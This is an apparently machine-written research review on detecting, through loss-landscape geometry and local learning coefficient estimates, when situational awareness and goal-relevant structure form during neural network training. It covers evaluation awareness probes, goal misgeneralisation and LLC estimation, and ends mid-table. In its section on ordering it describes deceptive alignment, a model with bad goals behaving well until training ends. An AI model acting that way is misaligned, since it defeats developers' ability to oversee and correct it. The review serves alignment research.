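# Detecting when situational awareness and goal-relevant structure form during neural network training

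## What is to be detected, and how training geometry might reveal it

Developmental interpretability studies how internal structure forms in a neural network during training. Most research on the inner workings of AI models examines the finished model, but developmental work compares a model with its earlier states to find when its internal organisation changes. Some researchers hope to turn this into a warning system. If a model acquires knowledge of its own situation, or structure that directs it towards a goal, the change may show up in measurements of the geometry of its loss during training. Developers could then inspect the model, or alter or stop its training.

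### Training, and how researchers look inside a model

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, which are set by training. The loss measures how badly the network's outputs fit the training data. The standard training procedure, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), lowers the loss in small steps. Each step takes a batch of examples, computes which slight change to the parameters would reduce the loss on them, and applies that change. Developers save copies of the parameters during training, called checkpoints. The loss landscape is the loss as a function of all the parameters, where each possible setting is a location and the loss is its height. Near a checkpoint, some changes to the parameters leave the loss as it was, while others raise it steeply. The local learning coefficient (LLC), the main measurement in this field,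 quantifies how freely the parameters can move without raising the loss, with lower values meaning more freedom.

Most current language models are transformers, networks that process text as tokens (words or pieces of words) through a stack of layers. The layers contain attention heads, which carry information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. A circuit is a set of components that together carry out an identifiable computation. To learn how much a model depends on a component, researchers ablate it, meaning they remove or replace its output, and observe what goes wrong. A linear probe is a simple classifier fitted to the network's internal activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer. It shows whether a weighted sum of those numbers reveals some property of the input, such as the language of a sentence, without changing the network's computation.

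A chat model usually goes through several stages of training in order. Pretraining teaches it to predict the next token in a large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on examples of good answers. Preference optimisation uses pairs of answers in which people or another model preferred one over the other. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model's own attempts at tasks, for example when a solution is correct. Self-knowledge and goals could form in any of these stages, so a detector that works only in pretraining would miss whatever forms later.

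### Situational awareness

Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances, such as whether it is in training or under test, together with its ability to act on that knowledge. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same definition and divides the property into self-knowledge, inferences about the present situation, and actions based on both. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) instead describes five ascending levels: identifying itself as an AI, telling one context from another, understanding its own training, reasoning about how its outputs will affect its future, and predicting its own behaviour. For detection, it is enough to distinguish a model's knowledge of facts about itself, its recognition of a test, and behaviour that depends on either.

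A model can repeat a sentence about itself as it would any other sentence from its training text, so it is easy to mistake such statements for deeper self-knowledge. Models also get these facts wrong. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), four reasoning models (models that write out intermediate steps before they answer) named the correct model family in 314 trials and confused it in four, while models without such reasoning showed no clear recognition of their own identity. In *STEMMA* (2026), a framework that tests whether models identify themselves consistently, models that named the wrong company as their maker mostly chose Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. This is plausibly because training data contain a good deal of text from those companies' chatbots. If so, even a correct answer to "who made you?" may only repeat a phrase that is common in the training data.

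Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested rather than used for real. A model can have it without changing its behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compares how well each of 37 open-weight (publicly downloadable) models detects a test, how far its behaviour shifts with the framing of a request, and whether its activations hold a usable signal. One of the 15 correlations between these measures was significant. A shift in behaviour also doesn't prove that a model recognised a test. One model flatly refused 16.5% of requests framed as real and 10.7% of the same requests framed as hypothetical, which might reflect awareness of a test or just a different reading of the word "hypothetical".

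Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 empirical studies and graded them on eight properties relevant to loss of human control. They rated situational awareness "weakly implausible", with three study assessments against the property, two in favour and one too weak to count. They argue that the studies conflate calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy), memorisation, consistency of behaviour and true self-modelling. A model that recognises a public benchmark may have seen it in training, and scores on one widely used dataset for situational awareness correlate moderately with scores on a test of general knowledge. The verdict is also sensitive to the scoring method. Stricter scoring changes it to "highly implausible", while more generous scoring reverses it to "weakly plausible", a reversal that happened with no other property in the review. Because the assessed models date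 from mid-2025 or earlier, the result is more useful for judging the tests than for describing current systems.

A probing experiment shows how hard the definition is to apply. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained a linear probe on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model, to separate benchmark questions from the opening messages of ordinary users. The probe flagged 98.8% of the benchmark questions and none of the user messages as tests, but it was detecting the layout of a benchmark. When Devbunova had another model rewrite user messages as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems, with no mention of an evaluation, the probe flagged 94.5% of them as tests. It flagged none of the conversational test items, and rewriting user messages in a formal academic tone made almost no difference.

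Devbunova largely fixed this by training a second probe on all four combinations of format and purpose. The false alarm rate on the rewritten messages fell to 7.2%, and the new probe caught every conversational test item. This is better but not conclusive evidence that the activations carry information about purpose, because the opening lines of a dialogue dataset stood in for conversational tests, and the probe may have learned to recognise that dataset. A readable signal also doesn't prove that the model uses it. Nayan and colleagues found the same problem without probes when they asked models directly whether prompts of this kind were tests. One model scored 0.676 on ordinary transcripts, where 0.5 is chance, but 0.508 on these prompts. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) similarly reports that a probe direction deliberately built to contain no information about evaluation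 still recovers much of each published score.

The definition above counts only a response to being tested as evaluation awareness, so a response to lettered answer options doesn't qualify. Anyone who uses a rise in a probe's score to date the arrival of evaluation awareness first has to rule out that the lettered options caused the rise.

### Goal-relevant structure

Goal-relevant structure is internal structure that makes a model steer towards a particular outcome even when circumstances change. A goal is a reasonable explanation if the model then takes a different route to the same outcome, but not if it keeps behaving the same way and the outcome changes.

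A model's competence is separate from its goals. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, find its way to a goal square in mazes drawn in text. The share of optimal moves fell as the mazes grew and the walls became denser. The goal had not changed, so a low score in a hard maze measures ability. When they rotated or mirrored a maze, or swapped start and goal, performance stayed the same, as one would expect if the model steers by the goal rather than by incidental features of the layout.

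In the same experiment, the model had a habit that looks like a goal. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key in every run. Arghal and colleagues then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves went towards the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them, the model collected the key 67.3% of the time, and it reached the goal slightly less often than in the same maze without a key. The model probably associates keys with progress, and this association persists where it serves no purpose. An observer who saw only the runs with keys might conclude instead that the model wants keys.

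Arghal and colleagues also probed the model's activations. They recovered a coarse map with the approximate positions of the model and the goal, as well as plans several moves long, and the model's actions broadly agreed with what they decoded. Goal-relevant structure in a language model might look roughly like this. To show that the map guides the model's actions, however, researchers would need to change the map and see the route change to match.

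The hard case for this definition comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), which trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game in which the player starts at the left of a level, has to avoid enemies and obstacles, and is rewarded only for touching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end. When it was in a random place, the agents still got past the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, usually passing the coin by. Some touched it on the way, so raw success rates are misleading. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent collected the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%, a small difference that may come from better survival alone.

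So the agents did not pursue the coin. Did they pursue anything? Langosco and colleagues offer a formal test. Take a trajectory τ, the record of what the agent did, and compare two explanations of it. On the first, the agent was optimising some reward function R, and the probability of the trajectory is an average over possible reward functions, weighted by how plausible each was beforehand:

p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) · η(R)

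On the other, the agent was a mere "device", a fixed rule d for choosing actions, and the average runs over such rules:

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) · η(d)

If the agent explanation gives the higher probability on average, but the agent earns little of the intended reward, Langosco and colleagues call the result goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent capably pursues the wrong goal. They computed the two quantities explicitly only for a small grid world. For CoinRun, whether the result counts as goal misgeneralisation is a matter of judgement and could go either way. Every level begins on the left and ends on the right, so an agent that aims for the end behaves like one that keeps moving right while avoiding danger. Their further experiments favoured "move right" over the rival hypothesis "move to the wall". Because moving right is a direction rather than an outcome, this puts the agent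 nearer to skill plus habit than to a goal in the sense defined above. The natural test would be a level that ends on the left.

The case is useful because small changes to the training levels can change the result. Randomizing the coin's position in just 2% of training levels made agents much better at pursuing the coin, and in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find coins placed anywhere. All these agents would perform much the same on the original training levels. Training performance therefore does not show which structure has formed, which is the main reason to look for another signal.

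### Why the order matters

If a model already has goals its developers would endorse when it learns that it is an AI in training, it could use that knowledge to keep those goals intact and to ask for help where they are unclear. A model with bad goals could use the same knowledge to behave well until training is over, which alignment researchers call deceptive alignment. One plan for training safe models is therefore to teach a model about its situation only once its goals are good. Developers would restart training if situational awareness appeared in a model without goals, or if undesirable goals appeared at all.

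Critics have pointed out that it may not be possible to instill a model's goals before it develops situational awareness. A model can hardly aim at human flourishing before it understands what humans are, and by then it may understand a lot about itself. On that view, researchers should monitor whether goals stay safe as awareness grows. Both approaches require knowing when each property forms, and no one has a dependable way to find out.

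### The 2023 agenda and its later form

*Towards Developmental Interpretability*, a July 2023 research agenda associated with the research organisation Timaeus, proposed looking for phase transitions. In physics, a phase transition is an abrupt change in how a system is organised, as when water freezes. The agenda's leading example is the induction head, an attention head that helps a model continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. Induction heads appear rather suddenly in training, at about the time models get markedly better at learning from their context.

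The practical programme is to detect when structural changes happen during training, localise them to a subset of the parameters, and place them in the context of the structures already present. At a minimum, this would show when and where to apply other methods. Ideally, developers could prevent misaligned values or dangerous capabilities such as deceptiveness from forming, or abort training when they detect the transition. The agenda lists situational awareness among the problems that call for some understanding of a model's internals.

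The theory behind the agenda is singular learning theory, a branch of statistics founded by Sumio Watanabe. It concerns Bayesian inference, which starts with a probability distribution over parameter settings and updates it as data come in. For models such as neural networks, the updated distribution, called the posterior, can jump from one region of parameter space to another. The agenda's conjecture is that most of the abrupt changes reported in training are phase transitions of this kind. One obvious difficulty, acknowledged in the agenda, is that a training run follows a single path through the loss landscape, like one particle, and a single particle does not have phase transitions. The hope is that the abrupt changes in training and the jumps in the posterior share a cause, because the geometry of the loss landscape shapes both the path of SGD and the posterior.

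The agenda names four ways it could fail. Transitions might be too infrequent, with induction heads forming abruptly but almost everything else accumulating gradually. They might be too frequent, with some part of the network always in transition and no way to pick out the important cases. They might be too large, each involving so much of the network that researchers would have to reinterpret the whole model every time. Or they might be too isolated, so that understanding many individual structures would still not explain the finished model. There was already some evidence against the worry about size in 2023, since networks can learn well even when training is restricted to a very small subspace of their parameters. Proponents answered the worry about frequency by arguing that transitions probably come in a range of sizes and that the large ones are easiest to find. They also conceded that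 the transitions that matter for safety might all be small, and that detecting those would take heavy computation or new ideas.

A review later posted with *Towards Developmental Interpretability* was favourable, but the reviewer thought that explaining generalisation, with or without phase transitions, should be central. The reviewer also said the theory lacked a link from ideal Bayesian inference to SGD and an account of what is special about the architectures people actually use.

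The position paper *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) moves some way in that direction. It describes a chain in which structure in the data shapes the loss landscape, the landscape shapes the course of training, and training produces the internal structure that determines how a model behaves on new inputs. With most alignment methods, developers act on the data and hope that good behaviour results. The paper calls for a better understanding of the steps in between, so that researchers can both interpret a model's structure and shape it by choosing data deliberately, which the paper calls patterning. Its main argument does not involve halting a training run when an alarm is triggered.

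It does give a precise reason why geometry might matter for goals. Let u be a simple but misaligned solution and v a complex, aligned one that fits the data slightly better. Write ℓ for the average loss of a solution on n examples and λ for its LLC. To a good approximation the posterior prefers the solution with the smaller value of

n · ℓ + λ · log n

The loss term grows faster than the complexity term, so with enough data v must win. Until then u can be ahead, and it stays ahead as long as

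n / log n < (λ(v) − λ(u)) / (ℓ(u) − ℓ(v))

If, for illustration, v has an LLC higher by 5 and a loss lower by 0.01, the right-hand side is 500 and the preference switches at about 4,200 examples. With fewer examples, the misaligned solution is favoured even though the data correctly specify the aligned one. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues note that SGD is not Bayesian inference, but cite an experiment on small transformers trained on regression problems. Training first approached a general solution with a low estimated LLC, then moved to a memorising solution with a higher one, much as the formula suggests.

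A move from u to v is a change between solutions with different LLCs, so a series of LLC estimates across checkpoints might reveal it. But training could also settle at u, and an alarm triggered by transitions would then have nothing to detect. The paper notes that reinforcement learning adds another complication, because the model's actions help determine the data it learns from next.

### Sudden or gradual formation

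The best argument for concentrating on sudden changes is that they can't be predicted by extrapolating from earlier behaviour. When a model changes slowly, people watching its behaviour can see where it is heading and have time to respond. Abrupt gains in capability do occur, during training or with scale, and *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) lists names that researchers have given them, including breakthroughs, emergence, breaks and phase transitions.

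The objection is that dangerous traits may not form in abrupt transitions. Even in grokking, where a network memorises its training data first and generalises much later, the part of the network that generalises may strengthen continuously, which would make it hard to name the step at which it formed. Proponents of the agenda replied that they do not expect every dangerous capability to arrive in a transition, but that those that do are harder to anticipate and so are a sensible place to start. They added that a part of the network can grow steadily while its effect on the overall computation changes abruptly.

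The reply is a fair defence of research priorities, but it is an incomplete basis for an alarm because it depends on gradual change being visible from outside the model to someone who knows what to measure. That assumption is least safe for evaluation awareness. A model that slowly gets better at recognising tests may also behave differently in the tests meant to reveal this ability, so the behavioural trend could look flat throughout.

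### Five conditions

The proposal for a geometric alarm on self-knowledge or goals can be broken down into five conditions that must all hold for the alarm to work. Any one of them can fail while the others hold. Neither the agenda nor the position paper lists these conditions.

1. The property forms within a limited stretch of training. If evaluation awareness builds up evenly from the start of pretraining to the end of reinforcement learning, there is no particular moment to detect.

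2. The measurement registers the formation. A trait might form quickly and still involve so few parameters, or matter for so little of the data, that the loss landscape barely changes.

3. Researchers can attribute the change to the property. A large model learns many things at once, and a shift in geometry that coincides with better recognition of tests might come from better recognition of multiple-choice questions.

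4. The estimate is valid at the scale concerned. The LLC has an exact mathematical definition, but for a real network researchers can only estimate it by sampling, and a procedure that is accurate for a small network may be wrong for one with billions of parameters.

5. The signal comes in time to act. An analysis of checkpoints completed after the training run can help to explain the model. To stop or redirect training, developers need the result while the run is still going, and preferably before the model can use what it has learned about itself.

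## The local learning coefficient and its estimation

LLC estimates for real networks can be far from the exact value. Reading a curve of these estimates as a record of what formed during training requires knowing both what the LLC measures and what else affects the estimates.

### Definition by volume

Take a local minimum w*, a parameter setting from which no small change lowers the loss. Choose a small tolerance ε and consider all nearby settings whose loss is less than ε above the loss at w*. These settings fill a volume V(ε), which shrinks as the tolerance shrinks. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapted a theorem of Watanabe's to describe how fast:

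V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the LLC, c is a constant that does not affect it, and the multiplicity m is a whole number. When m is 1, the logarithm disappears, and halving the tolerance divides the volume by 2^λ.

Suppose a model has a single parameter u and its loss is u². The settings with loss below ε run from −√ε to √ε, a length of 2ε^(1/2), so the LLC is the exponent of ε, 1/2. If the loss is u⁴, the length is 2ε^(1/4) and the LLC is 1/4, because the loss is flatter near its minimum and more settings stay below a small ε. A parameter that the model does not use contributes 0, because its range does not shrink as ε does.

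With two parameters and the loss u² + v², the region with loss below ε is a disc of area πε, and the LLC is 1. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) explains how the loss (u + v)² differs. The data determine only the sum of u and v, so raising u and lowering v by the same amount does not change the loss, and the low-loss settings form a strip along the line u = −v. The strip's width is proportional to ε^(1/2) and its length is fixed, so the LLC is 1/2 despite the two parameters.

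The logarithm matters for losses such as u²v², which is zero along both axes. Within the square from −1 to 1, the low-loss region has area 4√ε · (1 + ½ log 1/ε). The LLC is again 1/2, but the multiplicity is 2.

### Why not count parameters or read the curvature?

In a classical statistical model, the data determine every parameter and the loss is quadratic near its minimum. The LLC of such a model with d parameters is d/2, so it adds no information beyond the parameter count. Neural networks are far from this case. *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Barajas-Solano, 2026) estimated an LLC of about 9.5 for a network of 20,601 parameters that solves a heat equation, where d/2 would be about 10,300. The estimate hardly changed across random seeds, batch sizes and learning rates, though the true value for this network is unknown.

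The usual alternative is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, whose eigenvalues are the curvatures in different directions. For a purely quadratic loss, the LLC is half the number of non-zero curvatures. But u⁴ and an unused parameter both have zero curvature at the minimum, though their LLCs are 1/4 and 0 respectively. Curvature also depends on the units. Measuring u in units ten times as large raises the curvature of u² a hundredfold but leaves its LLC at 1/2. Lau and colleagues prove that the LLC stays the same under any smooth, reversible change of variables.

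The two measures can also move in opposite directions during training. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) trained small two-layer networks on modular addition (addition on a clock face, here with 53 hours). Averaged over 100 random seeds, the estimated LLC and the total curvature both peaked before the networks generalised and then fell. After accuracy levelled off, the LLC estimate kept falling but the total curvature began to rise. Cullen and colleagues think the networks were still simplifying internally while the directions that remained in use grew steeper.

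*You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong* (2023), a post that explained the LLC to alignment researchers, gives one intuition for why it should reflect internal structure. The format in which two modules in a network exchange information can often change without changing the information itself. Each such freedom lowers the LLC, so the LLC contains some information about where the modules and the boundaries between them are.

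The LLC does not show what a network has learned, and a low value may not mean that the network has learned something simple in the everyday sense. Lau and colleagues construct a model with one parameter w that blends the identity function and a random lookup table in proportions w⁸ and 1 − w⁸. The lookup table has an LLC of 1/16 and the identity function has an LLC of 1/2, so the lookup table counts as the simpler solution in this model. They concede that the example is contrived, and they suspect that real networks behave more sensibly.

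### How the estimator works

Calculating an LLC exactly requires a technique from algebraic geometry, the resolution of singularities, which is impractical for almost all networks. Lau and colleagues instead perturb the parameters at random, keep them near the checkpoint, and measure how much the loss rises on average. They draw settings w with probability proportional to

exp( −a · L(w) − (γ/2) · ‖w − w*‖² )

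L is the loss. The number a is nβ, the number of training examples n times an inverse temperature β, and a larger a confines the draws to settings with lower loss. The localisation strength γ acts like a spring that pulls the draws back towards the checkpoint w*. The estimate is the average excess loss multiplied by a:

λ̂ = a · ( average of L(w) over the draws − L(w*) )

If the volume below excess loss ε grows like ε^λ, then the density of volume at ε is proportional to ε^(λ−1). Weighting this density by exp(−a·ε) gives a gamma distribution with mean λ/a, so multiplying the average excess loss by a recovers the exponent λ. For u² the average excess loss is 1/(2a), and for u⁴ it is 1/(4a), so the exponents are 1/2 and 1/4.

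To obtain the draws, researchers use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is ordinary gradient descent with added noise and the spring:

1. Start at the checkpoint w*, with chosen values of a, γ and a step size η.

2. Take a batch of examples, compute the gradient g of the loss on that batch, and update the parameters by w ← w − (η/2) · [ a·g + γ·(w − w*) ] + noise, where the noise is Gaussian with variance η for each parameter.

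3. Repeat until the loss stops climbing, and discard everything up to that point.

4. Continue, record the loss at each step, average these losses, subtract the loss at the checkpoint, and multiply by a.

Each draw takes about as much compute as one training step. The same procedure gives a refined LLC if it varies only one component's parameters or computes the loss only on selected data.

The mathematical backing for this recipe is incomplete. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) explains that Watanabe's original method estimated a global coefficient, which would require a sampler to find the best minima in the whole parameter space. He proved that the estimator is unbiased in the limit of unlimited data when β is set in proportion to 1/log n. The local version replaces a hard boundary around the checkpoint with the spring, and Lau and colleagues only conjecture that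 this yields the true LLC for suitable γ. Researchers also depart from the recommended temperature. Cullen and colleagues set a to 30, whereas β = 1/log n would give about 160 for their roughly 1,100 training examples.

### What finite settings do to the estimate

For a quadratic loss one can calculate the estimate without sampling. Let μ be the curvature in some direction, so that moving a distance x raises the loss by ½μx². The loss and the spring together confine the draws to a bell curve with variance 1/(aμ + γ). The average excess loss in that direction is then ½μ/(aμ + γ), and the sum over all directions, multiplied by a, is

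λ̂ = ½ · Σ aμ / (aμ + γ)

Ji and colleagues give this formula in equivalent notation. For example, let a = 30 and γ = 300, with three directions of curvature 1, 10 and 1000. Each direction contributes 1/2 to the true LLC because its curvature is positive.

| Curvature μ | aμ / (aμ + γ) | Contribution to the estimate | Contribution to the true LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.091 | 0.045 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.5 |
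| 1000 | 0.990 | 0.495 | 0.5 |
| Total | | about 0.79 | 1.5 |

The estimate is about half the true value even though the sampling is perfect. The ratio γ/a, here 10, acts as a soft threshold on curvature. Directions far above it count almost fully, and directions far below it hardly count. With γ = 5 the same three directions give an estimate of 1.42, and with γ = 3000 they give 0.50.

If every curvature is far below the threshold, the formula reduces to a/(2γ) times the sum of the curvatures. The estimate is then a rescaled Hessian trace, which depends on units in the way the LLC was meant to avoid. But with a weak spring, the draws can leave the neighbourhood that the LLC describes. Ji and colleagues report that in a billion-parameter language model, draws under standard localisation moved each weight by several times its own size.

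Cullen and colleagues varied only γ and the sampler's step size on a single trained network, and the estimates changed by orders of magnitude. The relationship between γ and the estimate was log-linear at each of several step sizes. They attributed this to the way the accessible volume grows as γ decreases. The quadratic formula also implies that the estimate falls steadily as γ rises, because more directions drop below the threshold. They concluded that exact comparison between estimates and theoretical values is difficult, and that anyone comparing two estimates must hold the sampler's settings constant.

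Non-quadratic losses add another kind of error, which shrinks only logarithmically. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, calculated the estimate a perfect sampler would give for u²v² from a starting point near where the two valleys cross. Even with a = 10,000 and a very weak spring, the estimate is about 0.43, while the true LLC is 0.5. Cullen and colleagues describe one remedy, which is to estimate the LLC at several values of a and extrapolate.

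### Tests against known values

Researchers mainly test estimators of the coefficient on deep linear networks, because mathematicians have worked out these networks' true coefficients. A deep linear network multiplies its input by one matrix after another, with no nonlinear functions in between, so it computes only what a single matrix could. Its loss landscape is still complicated, because infinitely many combinations of matrices have the same product. The true coefficient tends to fall as a network gets deeper, even though the number of parameters grows.

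Lau and colleagues generated random deep linear networks with about a thousand to 100 million parameters and compared LLC estimates with the values given by a theoretical formula. The estimates were close to the theoretical values across the whole range, both at exact minima and at minima that SGD had found. These results are the best evidence that the estimator can work at all. The estimator needed separate tuning for each size class, with step sizes 25 times smaller for the largest networks than for the smallest, and some runs failed because the sampler diverged. The comparison was also slightly loose, because the formula gives the lowest LLC among all the best solutions, while Lau and colleagues measured at randomly chosen ones, where the true value could be higher.

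Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, removed that looseness by constructing solutions whose exact LLC they could compute. They tested highly degenerate solutions, which leave the parameters unusually free to move, in networks of up to about 100 million parameters. For more typical solutions, they could calculate the true value only in networks of up to about 10,000 parameters. Plain SGLD could give the right value on average, but a significant fraction of runs diverged at the step sizes where it did so. It was accurate at typical solutions and consistently too low at the most degenerate ones. A variant called RMSProp-SGLD, which adapts each parameter's step size to the recent size of its gradients, stayed accurate over a much wider range of step sizes, although it tended to overestimate at typical solutions.

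Hitchcock and Hoogland then estimated LLCs for individual attention heads in a small language model, where no true values exist. When the step size was too large, RMSProp-SGLD returned no number, while plain SGLD could return a plausible but wrong one. Getting no number is much better for a warning system, because the developer then knows to repeat the measurement.

No theorem explains why the samplers succeed as often as they do. Existing convergence proofs generally require the gradient to grow at most linearly with distance. The loss of a deep linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N, so this condition fails for networks with two or more layers. Deep linear networks also represent only one kind of degeneracy, so good results on them are weak evidence that a sampler will work on a transformer.

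### Checkpoints that are not at a minimum

All these tests used minima. A checkpoint from the middle of training is usually on a slope, where the definition of the LLC does not apply. The estimator still returns a number there, which can be negative, although a true LLC never is.

The reason is that SGLD includes gradient descent. If the loss falls in some direction, the draws drift that way, and their average loss can end up below the loss at the checkpoint. Cai works out the case of a perfectly straight slope with gradient g and no curvature. The draws settle around a point shifted downhill by a·g/γ, and the estimate is

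λ̂ = −a² · ‖g‖² / γ

With a = 30, γ = 300 and a slope of 1, this comes to −3. Adding one such direction to the three in the table would lower the estimate from 0.79 to −2.21. Raising a to get closer to the theoretical limit makes the problem worse, because a is squared.

Cai trained five small networks on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and applied the estimator throughout training. After the first epoch (one pass through the training data), the average estimate was about −3161. It became positive between epochs 8 and 9 and kept rising. Cai then changed only the reference loss, which is subtracted from the sampler's average loss. One version replaced the loss at the checkpoint with the lowest loss along the sampler's path, and another replaced it with the lowest loss that the sampler found around the final checkpoint.

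| Reference loss | Epoch 1 | Epoch 40 | Epoch 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss at the checkpoint | −3161 | 253 | 373 |
| Lowest loss on the sampler's path | 235 | 117 | 91 |
| Lowest loss around the final checkpoint | 4322 | 503 | 91 |

The standard estimate suggests that the networks became steadily more complex, while both alternatives suggest the opposite. None of the three is a true LLC at epoch 1, and much of the early rise in the standard curve is probably due to the slope levelling off.

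Lau and colleagues list negative estimates as a known problem and recommend smaller steps, shorter runs or a stronger spring. Smaller steps and shorter runs may leave the neighbourhood underexplored, and a strong spring can mask the effect of the loss landscape. Negative values are easy to notice, but a moderate slope might only lower an estimate from 50 to 30, and a reader couldn't detect that error from the estimate alone.

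Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, partly defend LLC estimates at checkpoints that have not reached a minimum. They break the patterns in a body of text into components called modes, and show in theory that LLC estimates are insensitive to modes below a certain strength. The estimate then describes the loss landscape for a simplified version of the data, and a checkpoint may be close to a minimum for that version even if the network still has fine details to learn. The inverse temperature controls how much detail the estimate reflects. This argument supports estimates from late in training better than those from the first epoch, when a network has yet to learn even the strong patterns. The insensitivity also means that an estimate at an ordinary inverse temperature may miss self-knowledge that a model learns from a small and unusual part of its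 data.

Another option is to replace the loss with a measure of how far a perturbed network's predictions depart from the checkpoint's, as Ji and colleagues do, which makes every checkpoint an exact minimum. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) proposes a related measure of local volume that also works far from a minimum and needs few samples. Changing the loss removes the negative values, but the estimate then measures how freely the parameters can move without changing the model's behaviour, rather than without worsening its performance on the task.

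### Do only relative changes matter?

Researchers who use the LLC to study training often reply that they do not need correct absolute values, because if the sampler settings stay fixed, the errors should be similar at every checkpoint and a rise or fall in the estimates would still be real. Lau and colleagues took this position for ResNet18, an image-recognition network whose true LLC nobody knows. Using the same sampler settings within each comparison, they found lower estimates for networks trained with higher learning rates, smaller batches or more momentum. These networks were also more accurate on new images. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) applies the same principle to models trained on different objectives by estimating all their LLCs with a single fixed loss function.

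Two studies directly support the reply. Hitchcock and Hoogland checked how often pairs of estimates had the same order as the true values, and found that RMSProp-SGLD preserved the order well over a wider range of step sizes than plain SGLD. Cullen and colleagues derived a formula in which the LLC of their trained networks grows linearly with network width and with the size of the clock. Their LLC estimates also grew linearly with both, although the absolute level of the estimates depended on the sampler.

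The quadratic formula shows how the reply can fail. Suppose one network has three directions of curvature 1 and another has two directions of curvature 1000. Their true LLCs are 1.5 and 1.0. With a = 30 and γ = 300, the estimates are 0.14 and 0.99, which puts the networks in the wrong order. Lowering γ to 5 restores the right order. Comparisons between checkpoints of a single network can be misleading in the same way. If every curvature in the earlier table grew tenfold during training, the estimate would rise from 0.79 to 1.20 under fixed settings while the LLC stayed at 1.5. Fixed settings make the errors equal only if the steepness of the landscape relative to γ/a stays roughly constant, the checkpoints are all close to minima, and the sampler is stable at each of them. These assumptions are reasonable for finished networks of similar design but much more doubtful for checkpoints from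 the start and end of one training run.

A turning point that appears at only one value of γ is suspect, so repeating the measurement with different settings is a sensible check, but another of Cai's experiments shows that it is not conclusive. Cai measured how much the loss varies across the draws, multiplied by a², which needs no reference loss and in theory leads to the same coefficient. After a correction for the noise of small batches, this measure fell early in training and rose again later in 19 of 20 combinations of network and localisation strength. However, a slope inflates this measure instead of making it negative, and when Cai removed the part of the variation that a straight slope could explain, the turning point disappeared.

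## A toy model of superposition

The most transparent test of the LLC as a detector of new structure uses a network with 18 parameters. Researchers can draw the network's entire internal structure on a sheet of paper, so they can see exactly what formed during training and compare it with the LLC. The network has no self-knowledge or goals, so it cannot show whether either would detectably affect the loss landscape.

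### Six features in two dimensions

Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, such as the presence of red in an image, that the network represents as a direction in its activation space. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) demonstrated the effect with small networks trained to compress a list of numbers and then reconstruct it. Each number stands for one feature and is zero with a fixed probability, called the sparsity, and otherwise random between 0 and 1. At low sparsity, a network with two hidden dimensions represents the two most important features at right angles and drops the rest. At high sparsity, features rarely occur together, so the network can represent more of them despite some interference.

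Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, worked out the case of six features and two hidden dimensions in the limit of extreme sparsity, where exactly one feature is active at a time. The network computes

f(x) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W is a matrix with two rows and six columns, b is a list of six biases, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column W_i is an arrow in the plane that represents feature i. If feature i has the value μ and the other features are zero, the output for feature j is ReLU(μ · (W_i · W_j) + b_j). The product W_i · W_j is positive only when the two arrows are less than 90 degrees apart, so four arrows at right angles do not interfere. With arrows of length 1 and zero biases, the network reconstructs four features perfectly and loses the other two.

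To represent a fifth feature, the network has to put neighbouring arrows 72 degrees apart, so an active feature also raises its neighbours' outputs. In the best pentagon, biases of −0.28 remove about two thirds of this interference when the active feature is at full strength. Arrows of length 1.17 compensate for the biases, but the network still outputs zero for any feature with a value below about 0.21. A hexagon requires a stronger version of the same compromise, with longer arrows and more negative biases.

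### The loss and LLC of each solution

Chen and colleagues proved that these regular polygons are critical points of the loss, which are parameter settings where the gradient is zero and training slows or stops. They catalogued 18 families of them, which differ in the number of corners and the biases. For a feature without an arrow, the network can output a constant 1/12, the feature's average value. A corner can also be dead, with a bias so negative that its output is always zero.

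| Solution | Features represented | Loss | LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square with a dead corner, two constant guesses | 3 | 0.153 | about 4.1 (estimate) |
| Square, one constant guess | 4 | 0.104 | about 5.8 (estimate) |
| Pentagon | 5 | 0.069 | 7 |
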